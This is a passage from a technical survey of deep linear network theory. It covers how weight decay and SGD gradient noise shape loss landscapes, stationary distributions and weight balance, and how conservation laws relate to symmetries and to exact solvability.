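*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies all stationary points in this way for any widths and any number of outputs, with white inputs. For three or more factors, a point is a local minimum if it contains the strongest modes without skipping any, each at the larger of its two positive solutions. A point that skips a stronger mode or has a mode at the smaller solution is a saddle with negative curvature. Saddles without negative curvature occur only when the penalty equals the value at which some mode's nonzero minimum disappears.

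Weight decay can therefore make a deep network harder to train. Wendin and Altafini prove that, without it, a network containing only the strongest modes is at a saddle without negative curvature if at least three of its matrices are zero on the missing modes. A small penalty turns such saddles into local minima when the layers are balanced. Gradient descent can leave the saddles, though slowly, but it cannot leave the minima without noise.

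Weight decay also usefully shrinks the weights in directions that carry no signal. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies square weight matrices that start as small multiples of orthogonal matrices. If the target has rank 3 and the matrices are $30\times30$, at least 24 singular values in each layer stay equal throughout training. Weight decay drives them to zero, so the network ends with low rank.

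### Where the conditions are not exact

For deeper networks with one output, Ziyin and colleagues could not determine in general when a nonzero solution for $b$ exists or gives the global minimum. They give sufficient conditions that depend on the largest and smallest input variances. When the inputs are white, these variances are equal, and the conditions become exact and match the thresholds above.

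Suppose instead that the input variances are 1 and 4, the signal has length 1, and the network has two hidden layers and no noise. The conditions then guarantee a nonzero global minimum for $g\leq0.25$ and rule out any nonzero solution for $g>0.472$. Between these values, the outcome depends on the direction of the signal. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* gives a formula that puts the transition at $g=0.25$ for a signal along the axis with variance 4 and at $g=0.397$ for a signal along the axis with variance 1. Neither paper has a formula for a signal that lies between the two axes.

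Noise also matters more in deep networks than in those with one hidden layer. With white inputs and equal hidden widths $h$, noise multiplies the value of $\lVert\mathbb E[xy]\rVert^2$ needed for a nonzero global minimum by $(1+\sigma^2/h)^{D-1}$. With $\sigma^2=1$ and ten neurons per layer, this factor is 1.1 for two hidden layers and about 6 for twenty. Ziyin and colleagues report a factor of $h^2$ in the condition for a nonzero solution in very deep networks, but their exact condition has no such factor. Without noise, the width cancels out of the condition.

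### Initialization and residual connections

Whether a deep network reaches the bad minimum depends on where training starts. If all $N$ weights start at the same small value $w$, the product pushes each weight up at a rate proportional to $sw^{N-1}$, while the penalty pulls it down at a rate proportional to $gw$. The weights collapse to zero if they start below about

$$\left(\frac gs\right)^{1/(N-2)} .$$

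For $s=1$ and $g=0.001$, balanced weights must start above about 0.001 to grow with three factors, 0.032 with four and 0.42 with ten. A weak penalty is fairly harmless with two hidden layers, but it can stop very deep networks from learning if they start from moderately small weights. With one hidden layer, even the smallest balanced positive weights grow if $g<s$.

For the same reason, the result of training also depends on earlier values of the penalty. If we slowly raise $g$ while training the three-factor example, the network's function stays nonzero until $g\approx0.472$ and then drops to zero. If we lower $g$ afterwards, the network stays at zero, because the origin is a local minimum at every positive $g$. Noise can carry the network over the barrier, but it can also drive a network towards zero, as the next section discusses.

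Ziyin and Ueda trained networks with two hidden layers from random starting weights with standard deviation 0.3 or 0.01. Training tended to reach the nonzero solution from the larger weights and the trivial solution from the smaller ones. Over a wide range of penalties, one of the two initializations led to a minimum that was not global.

The evidence that standard initializations are too small is weaker. Ziyin and colleagues compare the typical starting weight under Kaiming initialization, about $1/\sqrt h$, with an estimate of the size of the basin around the origin. For two hidden layers, they conclude that training is likely to fail if $\lVert\mathbb E[xy]\rVert$ is much smaller than $\gamma/\sqrt h$. But with white inputs of variance 1, a nonzero minimum exists only if $\lVert\mathbb E[xy]\rVert^{4/3}$ is at least about $2.1\gamma$. Both conditions can hold only if $\gamma$ exceeds roughly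 $9.5h^2$, far above any practical value. At ordinary penalties, networks that meet the condition for likely failure therefore have no nonzero minimum, so a different initialization would not help.

Their experiment does not settle the question either. They trained tanh and ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons on linear targets of varying strength. With Kaiming initialization, both networks stayed at the trivial solution when the target was weak, while linear regression still learned something. They would have had to compare different initializations of the same network to tell whether the trivial solution was a bad local minimum or the global minimum.

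Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, can remove the bad minimum in simple cases. If a shortcut skips the middle weight of a three-weight network, the output becomes $w_3(1+w_2)w_1x$. The error then contains the second-order term $-2s\,w_3w_1$, so the loss curves downward at the origin when $g<s$, as it does with one hidden layer. In general, the number of penalized matrices on the shortest path from input to output determines how the loss behaves at the origin.

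Many practical residual networks still have more than two such matrices on every path, because the shortcut needs a learned transformation wherever the number of channels changes. Ziyin and colleagues count five such bottlenecks in a typical ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and therefore expect it to behave like a linear network of depth between 5 and 18.

This was tested by training ResNet-18, which has about ten million parameters, for 100 epochs at different strengths of weight decay. As weight decay increased, ResNet-18's performance dropped to that of a trivial model, as in a deep linear network of similar depth. The performance of a linear regressor also fell, but never to the trivial level.

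This result is only indirect evidence for the theory. A strong enough penalty also makes the trivial solution optimal with one hidden layer, so the collapse alone does not show that there is a first-order transition or a bad local minimum. ResNet-18 also has ten outputs, ReLU activations that are not differentiable at zero, and usually batch normalization, which makes the output insensitive to the overall size of many weights. A stronger test would be to raise the penalty during training, then lower it and check whether the network recovers what it had learned.

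## How gradient noise acts at different depths

Like weight decay, the noise of stochastic gradient descent removes the imbalance between layers on its own. With one hidden layer, strong enough noise also drives all the weights to zero. With more hidden layers, noise alone does not drive the weights to zero, but it slowly makes parallel paths equally strong.

### A continuous-time model of the noise

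In stochastic gradient descent, the slope from a random batch of $S$ examples equals the true slope plus an error that averages to zero and has a variance proportional to $1/S$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, theorists usually model this as gradient flow with random kicks:

$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{T\,C(\theta)}\,dW, \qquad T = \frac{\eta}{S}.$$

Here $\theta$ contains all the weights, $C(\theta)$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and $dW$ is a vector of independent Gaussian increments with variance $dt$. The ratio $T$ is the noise level. Because $C$ depends on the weights, the noise can be strong at some values of $\theta$ and absent at others.

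In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025) solve this model for a family of linear networks of any depth. Their loss, like the one in the previous section, has no factor $\frac12$. This section uses one of their examples throughout, in which the input $x$ is Gaussian with variance 1 and the desired output is $y=kx+\varepsilon$, where $k>0$ and the label noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$.

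### The law of balance

Take two weights $u$ and $w$ with product $v=uw$ and the loss $(vx-y)^2$ for each example. Let $G=2x(vx-y)$ be the slope of this loss with respect to $v$. The slopes with respect to $u$ and $w$ are then $wG$ and $uG$. If $\bar G$ is the average of $G$ over a batch, one training step changes $u$ to $u-\eta w\bar G$ and $w$ to $w-\eta u\bar G$, so the imbalance $u^2-w^2$ becomes

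$$(1-\eta^2\bar G^2)\,(u^2-w^2).$$

Errors in $\bar G$ do not cancel here, because the square makes the imbalance shrink whatever their sign. On average, $\bar G^2$ equals $\mathbb E[G]^2+\operatorname{Var}(G)/S$. Since a step takes $\eta$ units of time, the imbalance shrinks at the rate $\eta\,\mathbb E[G]^2+T\operatorname{Var}(G)$. The continuous-time model keeps only the second term:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(u^2-w^2) = -T\operatorname{Var}(G)\,(u^2-w^2).$$

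Ziyin and colleagues call this the law of balance. It holds for any differentiable loss with the rescaling symmetry. The equation for the imbalance has no random term, so noise makes it decay without making it fluctuate.

In the example, $\operatorname{Var}(G)=4\left[\sigma^2+2(v-k)^2\right]$. Once the network has fitted the data, the imbalance decays at a rate of about $4T\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=1$, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of ten, it halves every 173 units of time, or about 17,000 steps. If the labels have no noise, $G$ is zero for every example at $v=k$, so any remaining imbalance persists.

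*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) shows that stochastic gradient descent approximately preserves conserved quantities, with a bound on the drift that grows as $\eta^2$ times the number of steps. The drift over a fixed training time therefore vanishes as $\eta$ goes to zero. This is compatible with noise eventually removing the imbalance, which happens at any positive noise level if the labels are noisy and training time is unlimited.

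This noise is special because of the geometry of the rescaling symmetry. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Mechanics* that rescaling leaves the loss of every example unchanged, so every batch gradient is perpendicular to the direction of rescaling. Each step therefore follows the tangent to a curve of constant imbalance. These curves are hyperbolas, so the step ends on one with a smaller imbalance.

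Isotropic noise, by contrast, adds independent noise of equal variance to each weight. The average imbalance stays constant, but individual networks drift randomly along the valley of solutions, and their spread grows without limit. Ziyin and colleagues simulated both cases. After 500 steps, stochastic gradient descent had reached a steady distribution with $u^2=w^2$, while the weights with isotropic noise were still spreading. They conclude that stochastic gradient descent is a poor way to sample from a Bayesian posterior, which also gives positive probability to unbalanced weights.

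For a neuron with several inputs or outputs, the noise in the gradients becomes balanced, but the lengths of the weight vectors need not. Suppose that the $d$ inputs are white, the $p$ outputs have independent label noise of equal variance, and the network has fitted the data. The law then gives

$$d\,\lVert\text{output weights}\rVert^2 = p\,\lVert\text{input weights}\rVert^2 .$$

With ten inputs and one output, the squared output weight therefore ends at a tenth of the squared length of the input weights, whereas equal weight decay would make the two equal. So noise does not always produce the balanced weights that Fukumizu's exact solution requires. In a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 20 outputs and 200 hidden neurons, Ziyin and colleagues found that the noise terms became equal and the norms of the two layers became nearly equal, as this formula suggests for $d=p$.

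### Finite steps without noise

The term that the continuous-time model drops, $\eta\,\mathbb E[G]^2$, acts even when every step uses all the data. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, study it in a network with one input, one output and any number of hidden neurons. Their loss has the factor $\frac12$, so each step shrinks every neuron's imbalance by a fraction $\eta^2(\text{error})^2$, as it does for a single mode. This shrinking stops as the error goes to zero during training. They prove that for moderate step sizes, the imbalance ends below its initial value but above zero.

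For a neuron that starts at $(1,0)$ with target 1 and $\eta=0.1$, the imbalance falls from 1 to about 0.956. Gradient flow is a good approximation here, but it is less accurate when steps are large or convergence is slow, because more error accumulates. Beneventano and Woodworth describe a trade-off in which slower convergence gives the imbalance more time to shrink, and a smaller imbalance slows convergence. They warn against relying too heavily on gradient flow, including Xu and Ziyin's solution, in which conserved quantities determine where training ends.

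Less imbalance also means a flatter minimum. The largest curvature at a minimum equals the sum of all squared weights, which is smallest when the weights are balanced. For two balanced weights with target 1, this curvature is 2, and gradient descent can settle at the minimum only if $\eta<1$. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, shows that from $\eta=1$ to about 1.236, the weights end up alternating between two values. Larger steps produce cycles of length four, eight and so on, then chaos, and the weights stay bounded only up to $\eta=2$. Hofmann also finds that at step sizes below 1, label noise keeps balancing the weights when balancing would otherwise stop.

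According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), the change in imbalance per step is second order in the step size in deep linear networks, as it is in networks with one hidden layer.

In larger networks, finite steps can also increase an imbalance. Kunin and colleagues derive a formula for the difference between the squared norms of two sets of weights linked by the rescaling symmetry. With weight decay, the initial difference decays exponentially, and training adds the accumulated difference between the squared gradients, which can have either sign. They tested the formula on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers, trained for 100 epochs on 100,000 small images. The predictions matched the measured values almost perfectly. But the researchers calculated the accumulated term from gradients recorded during the same run, so the test confirms how the conservation law breaks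 but doesn't show that the imbalance can be predicted in advance.

### Parallel paths under noise

The solvable model of Ziyin and colleagues adds up $h$ separate paths, each a product of $N=D+1$ weights:

$$v=\sum_{i=1}^h v_i, \qquad v_i=\prod_{k=0}^{D}u_i^{(k)}, \qquad \text{loss}=(vx-y)^2 .$$

This network is an ordinary linear network with one input and one output when it has one hidden layer, but deeper versions differ from ordinary networks because their paths aren't connected to each other.

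The law of balance applies to every pair of weights within a path, so at stationarity all weights in an active path have the same magnitude. Consider paths whose weights are all positive, and let $u_i$ be the common weight of path $i$. All paths receive the same error signal and the same noise, so a single random clock $M$ drives them:

$$du_i=u_i^{N-1}\,dM, \qquad dM=-\mathbb E[G]\,dt+\sqrt{T\operatorname{Var}(G)}\,dW .$$

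Without noise, this equation is the clock from the earlier sections, apart from a factor of 2 due to the loss. With noise, a nonlinear function of $u_i$ gains an extra drift, because the effects of positive and negative noise on the function do not cancel on average. Itô's lemma, the chain rule for stochastic differential equations, gives this drift.

With two factors, the lemma gives

$$d\ln u_i = dM-\tfrac12T\operatorname{Var}(G)\,dt .$$

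The right side is the same for every path, so the ratio of any two paths stays constant, as it does without noise. With three or more factors, noiseless gradient flow conserves the difference between the quantities $z_i=u_i^{-(N-2)}$. Under noise, this difference obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}(z_i-z_j) = -\frac{(N-1)(N-2)}{2}\,T\operatorname{Var}(G)\,\frac{z_i-z_j}{z_iz_j},$$

so it shrinks and the paths become equally strong.

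As found earlier, deeper paths grow apart while the network fits the target, because a constant difference in $z$ turns a small initial advantage into a large one. Noise then reduces this difference, but much more slowly. In the earlier example with two paths of three factors, starting strengths of 0.001 and 0.000512 led to final strengths of 0.977 and 0.023, a ratio of 42. With the present loss, fitting the target takes about five units of time. If $T=0.001$ and $\sigma=1$, noise then takes roughly another 1,200 units to reduce the ratio to 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, fitting takes 500 steps and reducing the ratio takes about 120,000, so a practical training run could easily end while one path still dominates.

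### Why networks with a hidden layer avoid the wrong sign

If $\mathbb E[xy]$ is positive, no path through a network with hidden layers ends training with a negative product of weights. Ziyin and colleagues call this sign coherence. In linear regression with several parallel weights, by contrast, noise leaves the differences between the weights unchanged, so one weight can end at 5 and another at $-4$.

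With one hidden layer, a change in the clock that grows a balanced positive path shrinks a balanced negative path by the same factor, so the product of their magnitudes stays constant without noise. Gradient noise shrinks this product at the rate $2T\operatorname{Var}(G)$, which is at least $8T\sigma^2$ in the example. Under gradient flow with $k=1$, two neurons that start at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ reach weight products of about 1.618 and $-0.618$. These sum to the target, with the second cancelling part of the first. With $T=0.001$ and $\sigma=1$, noise reduces the product of their magnitudes from 1 to 0.01 within about 580 units of time, and the first neuron then supplies nearly the whole output.

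Even with gradient noise, the starting weights determine how the helpful neurons share the target. In the continuous-time model, the clock multiplies $u_i+w_i$ by the same factor for every neuron, while noise removes the imbalances. The final strengths are therefore proportional to the squares of the initial sums $u_i+w_i$.

### Stationary distributions with and without a hidden layer

Once balance fixes the weights within each path and the relation between paths, only one stochastic equation, for $v$, remains. Because it has one variable, a standard formula gives its stationary distribution, and only one integral is left to compute.

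For linear regression on the example data, the result is

$$p(v)\propto\left[\sigma^2+2(v-k)^2\right]^{-1-\frac{1}{4T}} .$$

This distribution is symmetric around the correct value $k$ at every noise level. Its variance is $T\sigma^2/(1-2T)$, which becomes infinite at $T=\frac12$.

With one hidden layer, $v$ stays positive and has the distribution

$$p(v)\propto v^{\frac{T_c}{2T}-\frac32}\left[\sigma^2+2(v-k)^2\right]^{-1-\frac{T_c}{4T}}\exp\left(-\frac{\sigma T_c}{2\sqrt2\,kT}\arctan\frac{\sqrt2\,(v-k)}{\sigma}\right),$$

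where

$$T_c=\frac{\mathbb E[xy]}{\operatorname{Var}[xy]}=\frac{k}{2k^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The integral of this expression near $v=0$ is finite only if $T<T_c$. Above this critical noise level, the only stationary state has all weights at zero.

The growth of very small weights explains the threshold. Near the origin, each step multiplies two equal weights by $1+2\eta m$, where $m$ is the batch average of $xy$. The average of this factor is greater than 1, but growth over many steps depends on the average of its logarithm. For example, a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% leaves 75% of the original. For small steps, the logarithm of the weights grows at the average rate $2\mathbb E[xy]-2T\operatorname{Var}[xy]$, which is negative above $T_c$.

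The table shows exact results for $k=\sigma=1$, calculated from these distributions. The threshold is then $T_c=\frac13$.

| Noise level $T$ | Variance of $v$, linear regression | Mean of $v$, one hidden layer | Variance of $v$, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 1/9 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

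With a hidden layer, more noise at first increases the fluctuations, then reduces them by pushing the network towards the origin. Ziyin and colleagues call this fluctuation inversion. The distribution changes shape at $T_c/3$, before the collapse. Below this noise level, the probability density is zero at the origin and has a single peak near the target. Above it, the density is infinite at the origin, and in this example the other peak disappears at $T\approx0.20$. Even at low noise, the most likely value is below the target, at about $1-3T$.

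### Two or more hidden layers

For general depth, with a single active path and $v>0$, Ziyin and colleagues obtain

$$p(v)\propto\frac{v^{-3+\frac3N}}{g(v)}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{NT}\int\frac{\mathbb E[x^2]\,v-\mathbb E[xy]}{v^{2-\frac2N}\,g(v)}\,dv\right), \qquad g(v)=\tfrac14\operatorname{Var}(G).$$

The formula shows that the collapse above a critical noise level occurs only in networks with one hidden layer, although the paper's abstract attributes phase transitions to "deep" networks, a term that covers every network with a hidden layer. With $N\geq3$, the exponential factor goes to zero so quickly near $v=0$ that the distribution has a finite integral at every noise level. In a balanced path with small common weight $u$, the drift is proportional to $u^{N-1}$ and the variance of the noise to $u^{2N-2}$. Their effects on the logarithm of $u$ therefore stay comparable as $u$ approaches zero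 when $N=2$, but when $N\geq3$ the noise becomes negligible first, so the drift can slowly move the weights away from zero.

| | Linear regression | One hidden layer | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel paths of the same sign | constant difference | constant ratio | become equal |
| Wrong sign at stationarity | possible | impossible | impossible |
| Noise level above which all weights go to zero | none | $\mathbb E[xy]/\operatorname{Var}[xy]$ | none |
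| Noise level at which a single path has the same distribution as $d$ equal paths | $dT$ | $T$ | $T/d^{\,1-2/N}$ |
| Exponent of the tail of $p(v)$ | $2+\mathbb E[x^2]/(T\operatorname{Var}[x^2])$ | 3.5 | $5-3/(D+1)$ |

A linear network with one hidden layer already shows balance within a path, sign coherence and a tail that does not depend on the noise level. Equal paths and a benefit from width appear only with a second hidden layer. With two hidden layers, eight equal paths halve the effective noise level.

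The tail exponent describes how fast the probability of very large outputs falls. For two hidden layers it is 4, so doubling a large $v$ reduces its probability density by a factor of 16. The exponent is above 3 in every network with a hidden layer, so the expected loss stays finite at any noise level, unlike in linear regression. In very deep networks, the distribution depends on $T$ only through $TD/d$. Ziyin and colleagues infer that width should grow with depth, since a deep network with few paths collapses towards zero. This conclusion assumes that the paths are not connected to each other, which is true of few practical networks.

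Weight decay reverses the difference between depths. With one hidden layer and penalty $\gamma$, the critical noise level becomes $(\mathbb E[xy]-\gamma)/\operatorname{Var}[xy]$, which reaches zero at the weight-decay threshold of the previous section. Only with one hidden layer does weight decay replace $\mathbb E[xy]$ by $\mathbb E[xy]-\gamma$ in the distribution, although Ziyin and colleagues state this without that restriction. With two or more hidden layers, the origin is a local minimum at any positive penalty, and the noise fades near it. Noise can carry the network over the barrier in both directions, but eventually the network gets so close to the origin that it cannot return. With noisy labels, the only stationary state therefore has all weights at zero, although at low noise the collapse may take far longer than any training run.

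### Simulations with tanh networks

Ziyin and colleagues tested whether these effects also occur without an exact rescaling symmetry by comparing $\tanh(vx)$, which has no hidden layer, with $w\tanh(ux)$, which has one. At stationarity, $v$ sometimes had the wrong sign, but the product $uw$ never did. As the learning rate approached the point of instability, the magnitude of $v$ grew, while the fluctuations in the model with a hidden layer vanished before that point.

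These results are plausible, because the collapse depends on small weights, for which tanh networks are nearly linear. They are weaker evidence for Ziyin and colleagues' explanation of the edge of stability, where networks train to a low loss even though a slightly larger learning rate would make training diverge. Fluctuation inversion requires strong gradient noise, but networks behave the same way when every step uses all the data and there is no such noise.

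### Where the continuous-time model fails

The assumption of small steps is often doubtful at the critical noise level. For $k=\sigma=1$, reaching $T_c=\frac13$ requires a learning rate of at least $\frac13$, even with batches of one. At that rate, a single example with $x=3$ and $\varepsilon=3$ multiplies both weights of a network at the minimum by 7, which raises its output for the input 1 from 1 to 49. After that, an ordinary example can make the weights diverge. The finite expected loss in the table above holds for the continuous-time model, but actual training can still diverge in this way.

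The model is more reliable for weak signals. If $k=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, the threshold is about 0.098, and with batches of one, a typical step near the origin changes the weights by only about 20%. Ziyin and colleagues also derive a correction for finite steps, $T_c=\mathbb E[xy]/(\operatorname{Var}[xy]+\mathbb E[xy]^2)$. It lowers the threshold from 0.333 to 0.25 for the strong signal, but only from 0.098 to 0.097 for the weak one. The formula is correct for batches of one, but for larger batches the second term in the denominator needs a factor of $S$.

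The stationary distribution is also not unique. Weights that start at exactly zero never move, so any mixture of the trivial solution and the distribution for active paths is stationary. With two or more hidden layers, the initialization also affects how many paths remain active, and therefore the distribution of $v$.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, study fully connected networks with several inputs and outputs. They assume that the weights stay balanced and the modes stay aligned, so each mode follows its own stochastic equation. Without label noise, each mode settles exactly at its target strength. With label noise, its stationary distribution is approximately Gaussian. Their approximation puts the mean slightly above the target, but it ignores how fluctuations affect the average drift. In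 the exact solution for a single path with one hidden layer, the mean is below the target, at about $1-T$ for $k=\sigma=1$.

In experiments, the networks still learned strong modes before weak ones, even when the weights were not fully balanced or aligned. The noise in each mode peaked before the network had fully learned it, as predicted. Without label noise, the predicted peak comes when the mode reaches half its target strength in a network with one hidden layer, and 57% in a network with two. The model's timing matched the experiments much less well. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent took 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous-time model took 30.

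## How much of the solvability comes from the symmetry

The rescaling symmetry cannot fully explain why linear networks with one hidden layer have exact solutions, because deeper networks have the same symmetry and mostly lack explicit solutions. A common explanation is that the symmetry gives conserved quantities, which remove degrees of freedom and leave a problem simple enough to solve. Tarmoun and colleagues attribute the solvability of networks with one hidden layer to their conservation laws, and Xu and Ziyin suspect that more general models are unsolvable because they have too few such laws.

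### Four symmetries and three laws

Nguyen and Montúfar compare symmetries with conservation laws in a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Its function stays the same if we replace $W_2$ by $W_2C$ and $W_1$ by $C^{-1}W_1$, for any invertible $2\times2$ matrix $C$. Since $C$ has four entries, there are four independent ways to change the weights gradually without changing the function. Two each rescale one neuron. Another stretches the plane of hidden activity along one diagonal and shrinks it along the other, and the last rotates this plane. But there are only three conservation laws, because the conserved matrix $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$ is symmetric and so has three independent entries.

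The rotation is the symmetry without a law. To see why, take a matrix $C=I+\varepsilon A$ that is close to the identity. The weights then move in the direction $(W_2A,\,-AW_1)$. If $A$ is symmetric, this direction is the gradient of

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\left[A\left(W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top\right)\right],$$

which is a conserved quantity. For a rotation, $A$ is antisymmetric and this trace is always zero. No other function can have the rotation direction as its gradient either. A function increases steadily along its own gradient, but a rotation by 360 degrees brings the weights back to where they started, where the function must have its old value.

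Conversely, every conserved quantity gives a symmetry, because moving the weights along its gradient leaves the loss unchanged. There are therefore never more independent conservation laws than independent symmetries. Gradient noise breaks the conservation law by making the imbalance decay, but the symmetry remains because rescaling still leaves the network's function unchanged.

Because one law is missing, the starting imbalance does not fully determine where training ends. Suppose the network has to double its input, so the target is $2I$, and the conserved matrix is $\operatorname{diag}(3,0)$. Nguyen and Montúfar's formulas then give final singular values of 2 and $\sqrt2$ for $W_2$, and 1 and $\sqrt2$ for $W_1$. The final $W_2W_2^\top$ therefore has eigenvalues 4 and 2, but the laws do not determine the angle of its eigenvectors in the output plane.

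This angle also affects the speed of learning, because $W_2W_2^\top$ is part of the tangent kernel. The function and the conservation laws together therefore do not determine how the function will change, unless the conserved matrix has the form $\lambda I$. In that case, the two eigenvalues in this example are equal and the angle has no effect on the kernel. The matrix Riccati solutions require the same condition on the imbalance.

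### The complete count for one hidden layer

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, determined how many conservation laws a linear network with one hidden layer has. In their definition, gradient flow must preserve a law for every dataset. Laws are independent if their gradients are linearly independent, so the square of a law does not count as a new one. Let $Q$ be the matrix that stacks $W_1^\top$ on top of $W_2$, and suppose that its rank $r$ is as high as its size allows, so that $r=\min(h,\,d+p)$. There are then exactly

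$$\frac{r\,(2h+1-r)}{2}$$

independent laws, and the entries of $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$ supply all of them.

The proof concerns the directions in which training can move the weights. In the network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, the data affect the velocity of the eight weights only through the residual matrix $E$, which has four entries. From any given point, different datasets can therefore move the weights in four independent directions. The symmetries move them in the remaining four.

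However, alternating between datasets can produce a net movement in a direction that no single dataset allows, much as a driver can move a car sideways into a parking space by steering while driving back and forth. An operation called the Lie bracket gives these extra directions. Here there is one extra direction, so the weights can move in five dimensions and only three laws remain. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that the number of extra directions equals the number of symmetries minus the number of laws, provided these numbers are constant near the weights in question.

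A network with one input, one output and $h$ hidden neurons has $2h$ weights. If there are two or more hidden neurons and the two layers are not parallel, the formula gives $2h-1$ laws. Only one dimension is left at any width, which is why Xu and Ziyin could describe the whole network by a single function of time. With more inputs and outputs, the laws leave many more dimensions. A network with ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs has 200 weights but only 55 laws, which leaves 145 dimensions.

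### Three weights: enough laws, but no elementary formula

Even when the laws leave a single dimension, an explicit solution does not follow. The simplest example is a chain of three weights with product $u=w_1w_2w_3$ and target $s$. It has two independent imbalances, so one dimension remains, just as for two weights. With the clock $\tau$ that advances at the rate $s-u$, gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{dw_1}{d\tau}=w_2w_3,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{d\tau}=w_1w_3,\qquad \frac{dw_3}{d\tau}=w_1w_2 .$$

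Let $x=w_1^2$. Then $dx/d\tau=2w_1w_2w_3$, and the squares of the other two weights change at the same rate. They are therefore $w_2^2=x+\alpha$ and $w_3^2=x+\beta$, where the starting weights determine the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Squaring the equation for $x$ gives

$$\left(\frac{dx}{d\tau}\right)^2=4\,x\,(x+\alpha)(x+\beta).$$

For two weights, the same steps lead to $4x(x+\alpha)$ on the right-hand side, and the solutions are combinations of exponentials. The square root of a cubic usually leads to elliptic functions instead, which elementary functions cannot express. In terms of the Weierstrass function $\wp$, the solution is

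$$w_1^2=\wp(\tau+\tau_0)-\frac{\alpha+\beta}{3},$$

where $\tau_0$ depends on the starting weights.

Instead of the hyperbolic functions for two weights, three weights that start at $(0,1,2)$ follow

$$w_1=\operatorname{sc}(2\tau),\qquad w_2=\operatorname{nc}(2\tau),\qquad w_3=2\operatorname{dc}(2\tau),$$

where sc, nc and dc are Jacobi elliptic functions with the parameter $k^2=\frac34$. For $s=1$, the clock stops at $\tau\approx0.214$, and the weights end at about $(0.446, 1.095, 2.049)$. We do not need elliptic functions to find this endpoint, because the two laws and the condition $u=1$ reduce it to the cubic equation $x(x+1)(x+4)=1$. The conserved quantities therefore determine the path and where it ends, but they do not give a simple formula for how the weights move along it.

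Converting the clock back into ordinary time is harder still. With $P(x)=x(x+\alpha)(x+\beta)$ and positive weights,

$$t=\int\frac{dx}{2\sqrt{P(x)}\,\left(s-\sqrt{P(x)}\right)} .$$

The result contains logarithms and elliptic integrals and has no known explicit inverse. For two weights, the conversion instead leads to a scalar Riccati equation.

If two of the three weights start equal, the cubic has a repeated root and the weights are elementary functions of $\tau$. Starting from $(0,1,1)$, for example, they are $\tan\tau$, $1/\cos\tau$ and $1/\cos\tau$. But $t$ is still a sum of logarithms and arctangents that we cannot invert explicitly.

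With four weights, the polynomial has degree four and the solutions in $\tau$ are still elliptic. With five or more, elliptic functions are not enough in general. Labarrière and colleagues reported that chains with more than two layers and different starting weights have no analytical expression. Elliptic functions do give one for three and four weights, but only in terms of $\tau$. A chain of any length has one dimension left after its conservation laws, so the number of laws cannot explain why two weights are easier to solve than three.

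### Formulas without enough laws

Having few conservation laws does not rule out an exact solution either. Xu and Ziyin cite the count by Marcotte and colleagues to explain why their own solution requires data on a line, writing that the small number of laws "potentially implies the impossibility of solving a more general model than ours". The table compares several networks.

| Network | Weights | Laws | Dimensions left | Solution |
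|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of two weights | 2 | 1 | 1 | explicit for every start |
| Chain of three weights | 3 | 2 | 1 | time as an integral |
| One input, ten hidden neurons, one output | 20 | 19 | 1 | explicit for every start |
| Ten white inputs, one hidden neuron, ten outputs | 20 | 1 | 19 | explicit for every start |
| Two white inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs | 8 | 3 | 5 | explicit for an imbalance $\lambda I$ |
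| Two white inputs and outputs, tied weights $WW^\top$ | 4 | 0 | 4 | explicit for every start |

A network with one hidden neuron, ten inputs and ten outputs has only one conservation law for its 20 weights. But its imbalance is a single number, so the matrix Riccati solution applies to every initialization.

In the last row's network, the two layers are transposes of each other, so there is no imbalance and no rescaling symmetry. Training moves $W$ in directions $BW$, where $B$ is a symmetric matrix. Alternating between datasets adds the antisymmetric matrices, so $B$ can be any matrix. If $W$ is invertible, $BW$ can then be any direction, which rules out a conservation law. The network does have one continuous symmetry, rotation of its hidden layer, but as before, this gives no conservation law. Yet for a symmetric target $S$, the network's function $M=WW^\top$ satisfies a matrix Riccati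 equation with an explicit solution for every starting $W$.

This is possible because a conservation law has to hold for every dataset, while a formula only has to work for the given one. For a particular dataset, more quantities stay constant. The earlier example with tied weights and modes of strength 2 and 1 has one of these. If $K=M^{-1}-S^{-1}$, each entry $K_{ij}$ shrinks as $e^{-(s_i+s_j)t}$, so the ratio $K_{12}^2/(K_{11}K_{22})$ stays constant, at 0.36 in that example. This ratio constrains the path as strictly as a conservation law would, but it isn't one because its definition contains the target.

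Xu and Ziyin are therefore right that the laws are too few, but this does not prove that a more general model is unsolvable, though it could be, as they suspect. None of the solutions described so far covers a network with two white inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and arbitrary starting weights, and inputs that are not white are harder still. Proving that no solution exists would require showing that no formula of a specified kind satisfies the equations, which cannot be done by counting laws.

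### A gradient that is linear in the weights

Every explicitly solved network in the table has a property that the three-weight chain lacks. With one hidden layer, gradient flow for the stacked matrix $Q$ is

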